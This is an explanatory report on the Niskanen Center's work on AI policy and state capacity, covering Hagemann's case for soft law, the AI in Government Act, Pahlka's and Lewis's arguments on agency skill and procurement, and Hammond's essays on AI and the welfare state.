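# The Niskanen Center on AI Governance and State Capacity

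## The Niskanen Center and its early case for soft law on AI

The Niskanen Center is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on climate, immigration, criminal justice, social policy and how American government functions. Former staff of the Cato Institute, a leading libertarian think tank, founded it in 2014 and launched it publicly in January 2015. It is named after William A. Niskanen, an economist who advised Ronald Reagan and later chaired Cato. Its staff have written about artificial intelligence since 2016, though AI has never been one of its main subjects.

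The founders, Jerry Taylor and Joe Coon, had backed Cato's president, Ed Crane, against the Koch brothers in a 2012 fight for control of Cato. Both left soon after John Allison replaced Crane. At first they called the new center libertarian. In October 2018, Taylor renounced ideology altogether in an essay, "The Alternative to Ideology", and two months later the center published a manifesto, "The Center Can Hold", which described its politics as moderate. Some critics on the left still call the center libertarian.

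The Niskanen Center now supports both free markets and a welfare state that works. Its *2026 Annual Report* describes a free market and an effective government as "mutually dependent" and calls on government to invest in state capacity, its ability to achieve its policy goals. The center also lobbies, and employs government affairs managers for climate, criminal justice, social policy and state capacity alongside the analysts who write its papers. Taylor was its first president. Ted Gayer came from the Brookings Institution in August 2022 and stepped down in February 2026. R.J. Lyman, a longtime board member, took over in March, at first as acting president.

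The center took in $9.96 million in 2024 and spent $10.4 million. None of its known donors gave specifically for work on AI. Jay Faison, a North Carolina businessman, funded public education on climate, and the Linden Trust for Conservation funded work on a carbon tax. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research elsewhere, supported Niskanen's work on legal immigration. The Hewlett Foundation gave $400,000 for general operations, which the center could have spent on any of its work.

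Several people connect the Niskanen Center to related institutions. Its advisory board includes Tyler Cowen of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, and Eli Lehrer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Jennifer Pahlka, who writes on government technology, has been a senior fellow at both Niskanen and the Federation of American Scientists. Samuel Hammond moved from Niskanen to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Mercatus connection mattered most for the early work on AI, because two of the three people who wrote its main paper worked at Mercatus.

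### What Hagemann told the White House in 2016

Ryan Hagemann, who joined as an analyst of technology and civil liberties and had become senior director for policy by 2018, did that early work. Much of it consisted of regulatory comments, which are written responses to a federal agency's request for public views. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for views on AI, listing several topics. Hagemann (2016), in *A Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence*, addressed the social and economic effects in under 1,900 words.

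Hagemann's main claim about the danger of AI was that nobody could quantify it. He used the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which can be quantified, and uncertainty, which cannot, and classed runaway AI as uncertainty. He concluded that officials should not talk as though a known risk existed, and said doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". He thought artificial general intelligence and anything beyond it were unlikely in the near term, and said private researchers were already thinking about safety. His chief example was OpenAI, then a non-profit that said it had no need to earn a financial return.

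He was less dismissive of concerns about jobs. He expected some low-skilled work to disappear and thought government should respond with policies for growth, unemployment insurance, retraining and other public help. In a footnote, he also suggested better technology for matching workers to jobs, more research funding, and taxes on things like traffic congestion to pay for a stronger safety net. These proposals included a fair amount of welfare policy for an organization that still described itself as libertarian on the cover page.

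Hagemann formally recommended that officials discuss AI in measured terms, keeping to actual or predictable risks, and that they practice "regulatory restraint". He thought government could usefully educate consumers and bring researchers, companies and civil society together, but should avoid apocalyptic language, early regulation, and even the hint of legislation that might slow research. Regulators could step in once a cost-benefit analysis, weighing real harms against real benefits, showed a clear need.

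Hagemann's own premise is a problem for that test. If the gravest dangers are the ones nobody can quantify, a cost-benefit analysis can never include them in advance, so the case for acting early will always fail. He did not hold the benefits to the same standard, since he counted personalized medicine and new aids for blind and deaf people in AI's favor while they were still "on the horizon".

The forecasts also turned out to be wrong. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and general-purpose chatbots reached a mass audience in 2022. But that does not mean a rule written in 2016 would have been a good one. Few people at the time could have said what such a rule should require, and the case for waiting is stronger than Hagemann made it.

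He told OSTP to treat AI the way he had advised another agency, in a May 2016 comment, to treat the Internet of Things, the network of connected everyday devices. More comments followed in 2017, on a Commerce Department paper about connected devices in February, the government's advisory committee for emerging technology in March, and guidance for self-driving cars in October. The last known comment went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, in July 2018. *International Internet Policy Priorities* (Hagemann and Stapp 2018) addressed AI mainly as a tool for removing illegal or pirated content. Hagemann and Stapp thought automated filters were promising, but they wanted American negotiators to treat as a "red line" any mandate to use them and any rule that made a platform's legal protection depend on them.

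Alec Stapp, the co-author, was a technology policy fellow at the center. The two cited a 1997 Clinton administration framework for electronic commerce as their model. Under that framework, the private sector would lead and government would intervene lightly, if at all. They wanted the same approach for self-driving cars, drones, regenerative medicine and commercial space travel.

### The argument of "Soft Law for Hard Problems"

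That comment came with a working draft of "Soft Law for Hard Problems", the program's most ambitious product, which Hagemann wrote with Jennifer Skees and Adam Thierer of Mercatus. The *Colorado Technology Law Journal* published the article later in 2018.

Hard law means binding statutes and regulations. Soft law is informal governance through guidance, best practices, standards and negotiated codes that courts do not directly enforce. Hagemann, Skees and Thierer distinguished the two by procedure, not enforcement, since companies often follow soft law because they expect something harsher if they don't. An agency that writes a regulation must normally publish a proposal and take public comments, and most agencies must send their significant rules to a White House review office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). These requirements mostly do not apply to guidance. In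 the Niskanen Center's *All Roads Lead to Soft Law*, Hagemann compared soft law to the *mos maiorum*, the unwritten custom of ancient Rome.

The paper's explanation of why statutes and regulations fall behind starts with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, nobody can foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are plain, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. Faster adoption shortens the time between these two stages. Telephones took more than thirty years to reach a quarter of American homes, while internet access took seven. Scholars call the gap between a technology's arrival and the rules for it the "pacing problem".

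The authors then listed four reasons why government cannot close the gap by ordinary means:

- Procedure is slow, and officials are cautious because bad publicity can cost an agency its budget. (The authors cite William Niskanen's own work on bureaucracy here.)
- Old rules pile up. Words such as "shall" and "must" rose in the federal code from 403,000 in 1970 to nearly 963,000 in 2008.
- New technologies cut across agencies. A self-driving car may interest the regulators of road safety, consumer protection and communications at once.
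- Regulators lack the knowledge they need, and what they manage to collect soon goes out of date.

Companies, meanwhile, can move their work to other countries. Amazon moved much of its drone testing to Britain and Canada when American aviation rules delayed it, and the genetic testing company 23andMe was welcomed in Britain after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered it to stop marketing its home kit.

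On this account, three kinds of informal tool are used in place of formal rules. The most common is what the authors called "soft criteria," which include guidance documents, best practices, reports and advisory circulars. The FDA alone was issuing more than a hundred guidance documents a year. For self-driving cars, the Department of Transportation published guidance in September 2016 and replaced it a year later with a version much friendlier to industry. The authors admired the speed of that reversal.

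Another form of soft law is the multistakeholder process, in which an agency convenes companies, civil society, academics and officials to negotiate voluntary norms. NTIA ran such processes on facial recognition, the security of connected devices, and drone privacy. Hagemann took part in the one on connected devices. In the drone talks, newspaper representatives pushed repeatedly for an exemption, and the other parties granted it to win their support.

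The last kind is private pressure and consultation. An agency may let a company test a product under relaxed rules, called a sandbox, or it may threaten the company. For decades the Federal Communications Commission sent broadcasters letters of inquiry that carried an implicit threat to their licenses, and broadcasters changed their programs in response. Hagemann, Skees and Thierer disliked this tool and thought it undermined trust in the others.

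Their case for soft law rests heavily on speed, but their examples support it unevenly. They put the average time from a proposed rule to a final one at twelve months. President Obama ordered the drone privacy talks in February 2015, and the parties finished fifteen months later, in May 2016. The comparison is rough, since an agency may work on a rule long before proposing it. Still, a code that dozens of rival interests must accept may lack the speed of guidance that one agency writes alone.

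The paper also warns about abuse, borrowing the phrase "soft despotism" for what might follow if agencies governed by informal edict. It recommends that Congress write clearer statutes, specify which agency is in charge of a technology, and use hearings and budgets to discipline agencies that overreach. OIRA might also review more guidance. Under the paper's proposals, agencies would weigh costs and benefits openly even where no law requires it, courts would scrutinize agencies more closely, and lawmakers would consider deregulation before adding new controls, whether through hard or soft law.

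Hagemann and his co-authors had little faith in most of this. President George W. Bush ordered White House review of significant guidance in 2007, but OIRA reviewed one of more than 400 FDA guidance documents in the two years before Obama repealed the order. Broader regulatory reform had stalled for years, and most of the proposals addressed formal rules rather than soft law. They called direct limits on soft law "highly unlikely", which left closer oversight by congressional committees as the practical remedy. Yet in the same article they cited a survey in which senior congressional aides said that Congress lacked the skills and time to do its basic work, which would make committee oversight a weak safeguard if the aides were right.

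### The AI in Government Act

In 2018 Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and Cory Gardner, a Republican from Colorado, introduced a bill that seemed to put the theory into practice. Their AI in Government Act would have created an Emerging Technology Policy Lab inside the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing. The lab would have advised agencies on using new technology and helped them write more coherent rules about it. It would also have convened people from industry, government, universities and nonprofits, worked to keep American companies competitive abroad, and coordinated with OSTP and the White House budget office.

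The Niskanen Center (2018) welcomed the bill as soft law written into statute. The bill fit that description because its proposed lab would put multistakeholder talks first and would sit in an agency that doesn't write rules for industry, so companies could speak without fear of provoking regulation. The lab's recommendations could also later become best practices.

The second of these is hard to reconcile with the law review article. In the article, soft law works because hard law remains a threat, whereas the attraction here is that no one in the room can impose it. Both could be true at different stages, with frank talk first and pressure later, but then some other agency would have to apply the pressure, and the bill's supporters at Niskanen did not name one.

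Congress did not pass the 2018 bill, but a revised, narrower version became law in December 2020 as part of a large spending act. Instead of the policy lab, it created an AI Center of Excellence in the same agency to help the federal government with its own use of AI. It also required the White House budget office to issue guidance for agencies on buying and using AI, and the federal personnel office to identify the skills needed for AI work. The new center could still convene outsiders, but the law largely dropped the forum for governing private technology that Niskanen had valued.

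Putting soft law into a statute did not make it prompt, either. The budget office had 270 days to issue its guidance but took until March 2024, about two and a half years past the deadline. Congress also set the Center of Excellence to expire after five years, at the end of 2025, unless lawmakers renewed it.

### Accountability, enforcement and durability

Soft law has critics on both sides of the regulation debate. Clyde Wayne Crews, of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, calls it "regulatory dark matter", meaning rules that no legislature voted on and that courts can't easily review. His colleagues raise the same concern in *Limits of 'Soft Law' Approach to Tech Regulation*, which opens with the question of whether regulation of new technology can really be voluntary. A federal appeals court made a similar legal argument in 2000, when it held that guidance is "binding" for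 practical purposes if an agency treats it that way.

Hagemann, Skees and Thierer answered that an open process earns legitimacy because public interest groups can take part, bad arguments meet opposition, and people who helped write a code are less likely to attack it. The facial recognition talks are a hard case for this argument. Nine privacy and consumer groups walked out in June 2015 because industry would not accept a basic consent requirement, and the process produced its code without them a year later. Taking part is worth less to a group when the others can finish without it. The drone talks went more smoothly, but the newspapers got what they wanted, and they had the means to make trouble if they didn't.

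People who want more protection from AI companies object that a voluntary code cannot restrain a firm that prefers to ignore it. Defenders of soft law take this objection seriously. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) says it is understandable that the conduct of technology giants leads people to demand hard law. Hagemann and his co-authors replied that the Federal Trade Commission can punish a company for deception if it publicly adopts a code and then breaks it, and that the prospect of regulation keeps companies honest. But the Commission can act on this basis only against companies that make such promises, and the prospect of regulation matters only if the government might plausibly regulate.

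In 2025 the federal government gave companies little reason to expect new regulation. That September, OSTP (2025), the office Hagemann had advised nine years before, asked the public which federal statutes, rules, guidance and procedures "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Because the administration was looking for rules to remove, codes that depended on the threat of regulation lost some of their force. The request also bears on the critics' first complaint. Officials listed guidance alongside statutes and regulations as a possible burden, as one would expect if companies experience guidance as binding.

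Events have most clearly contradicted the authors' optimism on durability. They presented the quick rewriting of the self-driving car guidance as flexibility. The same ease let President Trump revoke President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and let the budget office replace its 2024 guidance on agencies' use of AI that April. When officials adopt a policy without Congress, their successors can drop it the same way. The authors knew this about executive orders, and warned that only a statute would make their proposed safeguards last. They were slower to apply the point to soft law itself, though a company planning years ahead may prefer a rule it dislikes to guidance it cannot count on.

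Their prediction that Congress would rarely legislate on new technology and that agencies would govern by informal means still describes federal AI policy through 2025 well. Binding rules for AI developers came from state legislatures instead, and set off a dispute over whether federal law should override them. The law professor Cary Coglianese examined soft law's record in environmental policy for a journal issue on lessons for AI. He found much appeal in it but also limits that officials should keep in mind, according to Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese assesses environmental soft law as a governance strategy* (2021). Thierer still defends soft law. *"Soft Law" & Emerging Tech Governance*, published on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog where he has long written, acknowledges soft law's "many shortcomings" but recommends it because agencies can adapt it faster.

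### After Hagemann

Hagemann left for another institute in 2019, and the technology program did not continue as a distinct line of work after he left. The Niskanen Center's 2026 report lists its policy areas as climate and energy, criminal justice, immigration, family policy, and housing and transportation, alongside state capacity. AI appears in the report as a source of electricity demand.

The closest successor is the State Capacity Initiative, which grew to five full-time staff in 2025. Its writers share Hagemann's view that federal agencies are too slow and too bound by procedure to deal well with new technology. They want to fix the agencies, whereas Hagemann took these problems as given and looked for ways around them.

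## Why AI in government depends on state capacity

In January 2024, at a Senate committee hearing on how AI might improve government services, Jennifer Pahlka argued that limits on AI would matter less than whether agencies had the people and the freedom to use it well. Pahlka had been deputy chief technology officer of the United States under President Obama and had founded Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology. She warned that heavy restrictions on agencies might not prevent the harms Congress feared, and that ordering agencies to adopt AI at once might bring no benefit.

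### What Pahlka asked of Congress

In *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, Pahlka (2024) left the design of constraints to AI safety experts and thought President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI struck a reasonable balance. But she worried that cautious officials would apply the order's safeguards to harmless tools that agencies had used for years, such as software that reads handwriting on envelopes. Government needs people who can tell a risky use from a safe one and have the authority to act on that judgment.

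She also questioned how much of the existing system was worth protecting. In SNAP, the federal food aid program, one in six eligibility decisions was wrong in substance, and counting procedural errors raised the rate to 44 percent. Those figures are a fair reason not to compare AI with an ideal caseworker, but they don't show that AI would decide better. A model trained on past decisions might learn the mistakes in them.

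Pahlka traced the shortage of skill to the way government buys technology. Agencies learned to buy software much as they buy pens. When Jez Humble, an engineer at the federal technology office 18F, tried to buy cloud computing, the contracting officer needed to know how much the government would use, but the point of the cloud is that customers don't have to know this in advance. After two hours, the officer explained that the government gets the quantity it orders, such as 100 sandbags.

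AI fits this system even less well, because its performance can change after purchase. A medical model built on one hospital's patients may work very differently at another, and if the contract ends at delivery, nobody is left to notice the difference. Few agencies could even be sure they could access their own data, because contractors often controlled it.

The hiring process made the shortage worse. In 90 percent of open federal competitions, the only screening was a résumé review by a personnel officer and the applicants' ratings of their own skills. Half of all hiring attempts failed, and willing technologists could wait nine months or more. Pahlka did not think government had to match OpenAI's million-dollar signing bonuses. It mostly needs people who can apply existing models, which many product managers and data engineers can do.

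Pahlka asked Congress to fund software continuously instead of in bursts, and to ask the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) which powers it lacked. One such power was pooled hiring for AI jobs, in which several agencies recruit from a single list of qualified candidates. She also wanted lawmakers to praise agencies' successes as often as they question failures, and to clear out old rules. California's unemployment program, where she worked during the pandemic, had nearly 10,000 pages of regulations, and a claims processor with 17 years' experience still called himself the new guy. AI could help find rules to cut, but Pahlka thought it dangerous to use AI merely to cope with the complexity, because eventually no person would understand how the program worked.

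### How a flexible rule hardens

In a September essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and American democracy, Pahlka (2024) explained that sensible rules often turn out badly because of what she calls the "cascade of rigidity". Each layer of a bureaucracy makes a general instruction a little stricter and more specific, until the people at the bottom have almost no discretion left.

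Her main example is the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), a law on protecting government systems from hackers. It gives software teams a menu of about 300 security measures, or "controls". A competent team would pick the ones that fit its system and spend its time implementing and testing them.

But the team can't launch even a simple website without signatures from managers at several levels. Most of those managers don't know which controls matter. To approve a shorter list, each would have to trust engineers who work far from them in the organization. Compliance officers gain nothing by approving an exception and can expect blame if something goes wrong, whether or not a missing control contributed to it. Any one of these people can reject the shorter list, so the team ends up implementing all 300 controls. The work adds months, sometimes years, and takes time from testing.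 The finished system may be less secure than the one the engineers would have built from the shorter list.

The law in this example is already flexible, so rewriting it would not help much. In a case from Pahlka's Senate testimony, the law never contained the requirement. In 1996 Congress told the White House budget office to give general guidance on making software systems work together. The guidance mentioned one component as an example. Lower offices turned that example into a recommendation and then into a rule, and a team working on GPS satellites couldn't get permission to remove the component even though it broke their software.

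Pahlka expected the same to happen to Biden's AI order, which called for public consultation, studies of how a system affects different groups, and ways to appeal an AI's decision or opt out. She feared that agencies would model the consultation on federal rulemaking with public comment, which takes four years on average. (Hagemann and his co-authors gave a shorter figure because they counted only from the proposed rule.) Under an earlier order on racial equity, 21 of the 25 agencies whose plans were reviewed reported serious trouble with the data they needed. The AI order also required every agency to have a chief AI officer. Pahlka thought these officers would spend much of their time approving purchases and writing more guidance, because program staff rarely understood their own systems well enough to ask for AI.

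Pahlka had little evidence that the cascade had reached AI. One official told health researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out ordinary statistics, but the mistake did not last. The budget office clarified draft guidance that seemed to let negative public comments stop a project. Its final version kept the strictest requirements for AI that affects people's rights or safety, which would hardly include software that reads envelopes. Pahlka could answer that a nervous compliance officer will ignore the distinction. Trump revoked the order before anyone could see how much stricter agencies would have made it. Her other claim, that agencies lack the skill to use AI, is easier to defend now, since revoking the order did not give them that skill.

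### The reform agenda of December 2024

*The How We Need Now* (Pahlka and Greenway 2024) turned this diagnosis into a program for the incoming administration and Congress. Andrew Greenway co-founded the consultancy Public Digital and helped found Britain's Government Digital Service. Pahlka and Greenway describe four faults in American government. Procedure piles up because critics demand it and officials use it to shield themselves. One set of Pentagon purchasing rules grew from seven pages to more than 2,000. Policy drifts from its purpose as it moves down the hierarchy, and officials who discover a mistake have no practical way to get Congress to fix it. Lawmakers add goals without dropping any. Agencies have outsourced so much work that they no longer know enough to supervise their contractors.

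On personnel, Pahlka and Greenway want a bold reformer to lead OPM, more authority for agencies over their own staff, and senior leaders with operational experience in every agency. OPM would phase out applicants' self-ratings for most jobs within two years, involve hiring managers in choosing candidates, and give employees fewer ways to contest discipline. The White House would shift the workforce from checking compliance toward delivering services. Congress would update the civil service law of 1978 while keeping its merit principles, and outside groups would look for compromises among the interests that might block the update. AI could screen large numbers of job applications if personnel staff know how to use it and answer for the results.

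To cut procedure, Pahlka and Greenway would put a senior budget official in charge of reducing the burden on public servants, and have agencies simplify guidance and propose rules for repeal. Congress would repeal obsolete statutes and amend two laws. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 requires agencies to get approval before they collect information from the public, and approval takes nine months on average. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 lets people challenge agency decisions in court, and Pahlka and Greenway think fear of such lawsuits makes agencies spend their time on defensive paperwork. Language models would help find obsolete rules. In Ohio, a team in the lieutenant governor's office used AI to identify 2 million words that the state could cut from its code.

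Of Pahlka and Greenway's recommendations, those on digital infrastructure matter most for AI. The main one is the product operating model, under which a permanent team runs a digital service and keeps improving it. Agencies usually run projects instead. Officials write requirements, a contractor builds to them, users test the result briefly at the end, and most of the staff then leave. When the software fails or goes out of date, the agency asks for another large sum and starts again. A product team starts small, tests its riskiest assumptions first, and keeps government employees in charge of any contractors. Pahlka and Greenway argue that this model costs less in the long run, but they illustrate the savings with invented graphs. They also cite some real cases, such as New Jersey's unemployment insurance team, which improved its system every few days during the pandemic.

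To support such teams, the White House would seek money for digital experts and shared platforms, and reconsider which technical work government must do itself. Congress would increase funding for the U.S. Digital Service, the Technology Transformation Services and a fund for modernizing old systems. It would also require agencies to show that they have the right skills when they submit a budget request. That would be a new mandate, although the two writers also want Congress to remove one requirement for every one it adds. The funding advice became outdated in 2025, when Trump made the Digital Service the base of the Department of Government Efficiency in January and the General Services Administration closed 18F in March.

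A short passage on AI safeguards repeats Pahlka's warning that consultation and equity studies could keep agencies from adopting AI at all, and recommends more skill and discretion instead. Pahlka and Greenway don't name the safeguards they would keep, and their closing recommendations don't cover AI safeguards.

They also want lawmakers and agencies to learn from results. Agencies would strengthen the offices that deal with Congress, and inspectors general would learn to accept reasonable departures from standard practice. Congress would hire and train more staff, set up a working group on oversight, and publicly credit officials who put results ahead of process. Its committees would ask what a team is learning as well as whether it is on schedule. Lawmakers would drop needless reports and rigid funding rules, develop tools for checking the results of laws, and consider creating an office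 to track how agencies carry them out. The proposals don't mention AI, but AI systems need this kind of correction more than most things government buys because their performance can change.

The best evidence for this part of the agenda comes from Universal Credit, a British program that merged six welfare payments. It had spent £425 million over three years without producing a working service when a new team of 15 people started again with 100 claimants in one small part of London, changing the policy as they learned. The system now serves more than five million households. The team relied on British ministers' power to make small legal changes quickly through a yes-or-no vote in Parliament. As Pahlka and Greenway acknowledge, the American system has nothing like it, so an agency that copied the team would still have trouble changing the rules as quickly.

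### Why AI tools disappoint in unchanged agencies

Ann Lewis, who ran the Technology Transformation Services under Biden, applied the same reasoning to generative AI and AI agents. In *AI in government*, Lewis (2026) imagines that OPM buys a tool to extract data from scanned retirement files. The process would barely speed up, because the paper records are stored underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania, and someone would still have to find and handle them. If reading a file takes two days of a sixty-day process, a tool that reads it instantly shortens the process by about 3 percent.

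Even real savings may not reach the public. Budget rules often prevent agencies from keeping what they save and push them to spend their full allocation. Lewis writes that this is why falling cloud prices rarely saved the government money. Contractors do most federal technology work, and they often also define the problem to suit what they sell. An old system moved to slightly newer equipment can be labeled "AI-ready".

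Lewis wants agencies to identify a bottleneck before asking whether AI could relieve it, and wants civil servants who understand AI to define the problem. A product team would then run the system with a clear objective, technical limits on what it may do, and human oversight. Agencies would begin with lower-risk work, such as cleaning data and summarizing documents. Lewis also likes the idea of an assistant that would help disaster victims apply to several federal and state programs at once. That example fits the argument less well, since Lewis says the assistant could help before agencies modernize all the systems behind it. Some AI tools may be useful without much reform, particularly when they serve the applicant rather than the agency.

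Lewis argues that government can't just give a very capable AI all its data and a set of goals and stop worrying about institutions, as some people expect. Government has hundreds of thousands of data sources, systems and legal authorities, and deciding who may connect them is an organizational problem. Lewis's doubts about the reliability of AI agents are weaker now, because agents have improved a great deal since January 2026, but the argument about authority still holds because even a better agent needs someone's permission to open a file. Samuel Hammond, formerly of Niskanen, is much less confident that existing agencies will last, and thinks AI may overtake them.

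### The State Capacity Initiative and its test case

The State Capacity Initiative works on the same four areas as the 2024 agenda. The Niskanen Center's *State Capacity* page gives a policy change for each:

- On personnel, a comprehensive civil service law covering job classification, pay, hiring, performance, accountability and labor relations.
- On procedure, changes to the APA, the Paperwork Reduction Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, a main target of permitting reform. Some would come through general legislation and some through laws for particular fields.
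- On digital infrastructure, action by Congress and agencies to write the product operating model into the way government runs digital services.
- On feedback loops, better practice in place of a particular statute. Congress would write laws with their implementation in mind, and its auditors would judge results more than compliance with process.

None of these is a law about AI. The initiative would help agencies use AI the same way it would help them issue passports or pay benefits, by improving the agencies themselves.

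In *The product operating model*, Lewis and Pahlka (2025) recommended that model for federal digital services generally. The main test of the model is *Built for the Veteran*, a case study that follows the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) over a decade. Solitaire Carroll, Sara Thomas, Holly Sydnor and Victoria Hernandez-Corretjer published it on September 24, 2026, with a playbook for other agencies. According to the Niskanen Center's *Proof that it can be done*, the work began as a study of better software and grew into one about how the whole organization set priorities and made decisions.

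Marina Nitze became the department's chief technology officer at 28 with no budget and no staff, according to the Belfer Center. She persuaded senior leaders that simpler services mattered and recruited the first U.S. Digital Service team inside an agency. By the end of 2016, the team had built Vets.gov, a well-regarded website separate from the department's main one.

There is some support for the claim in the study's subtitle that the department "rebuilt institutional trust". The Veterans Healthcare Policy Institute's *Veteran Trust in VA Has Skyrocketed in Recent Years* reports a survey of nearly 40,000 veterans who use the department's services. Eighty-one percent said they trusted it to fulfill the country's commitment to veterans, up more than 25 percent since 2016. But the department ran the survey itself, and trust had room to recover in 2016, two years after a scandal over hidden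 waiting lists. The survey can't show how much of the rise came from the product model.

However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has kept the department's purchasing on its High Risk List since 2019. The GAO has noted meaningful progress but continues to find problems. A department can evidently improve its digital services while its buying remains weak, which matters for AI because agencies will buy most of their models.

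*From fragmented projects to focused products* (Carroll, 2025) studies a single department. It can show that a change is possible and how people brought it about, but it can't easily separate the effects of the product model from those of everything else that changed in ten years. Carroll, the lead author, took part in some of the work, including a budgeting reform that "we tested" at the department, and so knows the subject from the inside but is not a neutral judge of it. The paper also notes that the department's technology structure differs from those of other agencies, which may find the results hard to copy.

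The study is at most indirect evidence about AI. Teams that already watch how their software performs should be better at noticing when a model goes wrong, but a rise in veterans' trust doesn't establish that. A better test would compare AI projects in agencies that use the product model with similar projects in agencies that don't.

### Abuse of power and automated decisions

A government that acts faster can also do harm faster, and many people who complain about red tape also fear an unchecked president. In *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy* (2026), Alexander Mechanick, who writes on procedure for the initiative, argues that the United States has too much of one kind of procedure and too little of another. Since the 1960s, Congress has added requirements for special studies and extra public input to those of the Administrative Procedure Act. Mechanick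 thinks these additions are very burdensome and do almost nothing to stop abuse. He knows of only one alleged abuse of power in Trump's second term that such a statute blocked, a plan to turn a warehouse into an immigrant detention center.

The APA has done far more. A court used it to block, in one month, the administration's attempt to halt a wind farm that was already 80 percent built. But the Supreme Court exempted the president from the act in 1992 and limited review of discretionary spending in 1993. Mechanick would repeal the added studies and consultations, close both gaps, and require a rigorous cost-benefit analysis for a small set of important decisions. He opposes speeding up government by keeping procedural disputes out of court, because that would remove useful checks along with useless ones.

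Some constraints make a government stronger. *The paradox of power* (Mechanick, 2026) gives the example of England after 1688, when Parliament gained control of public finance and the king lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Lenders could now expect repayment, so the Crown borrowed far more at lower cost and won a war with France. More recently, companies seeking federal semiconductor subsidies similarly worried that the contracts gave the government too much discretion.

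This is a good reply to the claim that reformers must choose between speed and restraint, but it exposes a disagreement at Niskanen. Pahlka and Greenway want to amend the APA because they think close review by judges makes agencies too cautious. Mechanick credits the same act with most of the legal checks on recent presidents. A law that discouraged trivial suits and kept serious ones could reconcile the two positions, though lawyers will disagree about which suits are trivial. Lawsuits are also slow compared with automated systems. A month is quick for a lawsuit over a wind farm, but an automated system could decide thousands of cases in that time.

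People affected by those decisions have the most to lose if reformers cut the wrong procedures. In *Rethinking State Capacity*, Vaheesan and Callaci argue that the current enthusiasm for state capacity wrongly blames democratic procedure for government's failures, and that effective action must go together with public participation. They are writing about government in general, but with AI, the procedures at stake include the ones Pahlka feared would become barricades, such as equity studies and the right to appeal. Without them, a person wrongly denied a benefit by software may never find out why.

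Pahlka answers that the present system already fails such people through wrong decisions and long backlogs, and that skilled staff who keep testing a system will protect them better than a one-time study. Mechanick's distinction between kinds of procedure also applies here. A right to appeal is neither a special study nor a request for public input, so an agency could keep it while dropping much of the rest.

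But appeals correct one decision at a time, and only for people who suspect a mistake. To learn whether a system makes more errors for one group than for another, someone has to compare many cases, as an equity study does. A good product team would do this routinely, but most of the agencies Pahlka describes don't have such teams yet, and she does not say which safeguards they should keep until they do. The courts' powers under the APA would not help many of the people in her examples either, because that act covers federal agencies, while states decide most claims for food aid and unemployment benefits.

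## Samuel Hammond's "AI and Leviathan" and its Niskanen roots

Pahlka and Lewis assume that the agencies they want to repair will still be there to use AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist and formerly Niskanen's director of social policy, thinks AI could undermine many of them before reformers finish. He made this argument after he had left Niskanen and was working for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. The foundation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) reposts the first of three essays he wrote in August and September 2023 for his personal newsletter, Second Best.

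It is unclear whether Hammond still has a position at Niskanen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond*, a biography dated September 28, 2026, gives his job as director of AI policy and chief economist and says he "remains a senior fellow" at Niskanen. The Niskanen Center's *Samuel Hammond* page still calls him a resident senior fellow, but its newest item dates from September 2022. The center's 2026 annual report, which is probably the best guide to whom it now counts as its own, lists Pahlka among its senior fellows but not Hammond. Either way, the AI essays are Hammond's work rather than Niskanen's.

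Hammond, born in 1991, was an anarchist in his teens and read futurists such as Ray Kurzweil online. He worked as an economist for the Canadian government, then moved to Washington in 2015 for a fellowship in the technology program at Mercatus, where two of the people who wrote "Soft Law for Hard Problems" also worked. In Part II of *AI and Leviathan*, he says he "learned to love the state" once he realized that a world without governments would soon produce new ones, because small communities would merge to defend themselves. When he left Niskanen for the Lincoln Network, later renamed the Foundation for American Innovation, his new employer announced in *Lincoln Welcomes Samuel Hammond as Senior Economist* that his work would cover state capacity and AI's effect on American institutions.

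### Social insurance as protection for open markets

*The Free-Market Welfare State* (Hammond 2018) begins with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's fear that capitalism would destroy itself. New industries ruin old ones, and the people who lose out may support movements that stop further change. Hammond argued that some countries had avoided this by combining free markets with universal social insurance, meaning public benefits that protect everyone against risks such as illness, old age and unemployment.

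His main American example was trade with China. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, imports lowered prices for millions of Americans but destroyed nearly two million jobs. Disability insurance restricts claimants' ability to work, yet in the regions that suffered most it absorbed more than twice as much of the shock as unemployment insurance and aid for workers displaced by trade combined. Hammond blamed the resulting anger for the election of nativists to Congress and the rise of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. Automation and rising productivity had eliminated nearly four times as many manufacturing jobs as Chinese trade in the decade after 1999, and he expected robotics and AI to cause much bigger disruptions.

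Denmark was Hammond's model. Danish law makes layoffs fairly easy, generous benefits support people until they find their next job, and one Dane in five changes jobs each year. When the wind turbine maker Vestas laid off about a sixth of its workers in 2012, the Danish government refused to bail it out. The US government had found it much harder to let General Motors fail in 2008, when the company had $100 billion in unfunded pension obligations.

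Hammond also compared rich countries and found that those with more generous income support tended to have freer markets when he left the size of government out of the measure of market freedom. Wealth or social trust could produce both, so the correlation doesn't show that income support protected the markets. Denmark's system grew out of a century-old bargain between employers and unions, as Hammond acknowledged, and the United States has no such bargain.

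Libertarians objected to the program itself. FEE's *No Such Thing as a Free-Market Welfare State* (2018) disputed the idea that only the state can provide welfare. The economist Bryan Caplan, in slides that name Niskanen among the libertarians rethinking the subject, called universal programs "folly" and said social programs create perverse incentives. But Hammond's political claim could survive both objections, because somebody still has to support the people who lose out before they vote against the market, and charity would have to be very large to do that.

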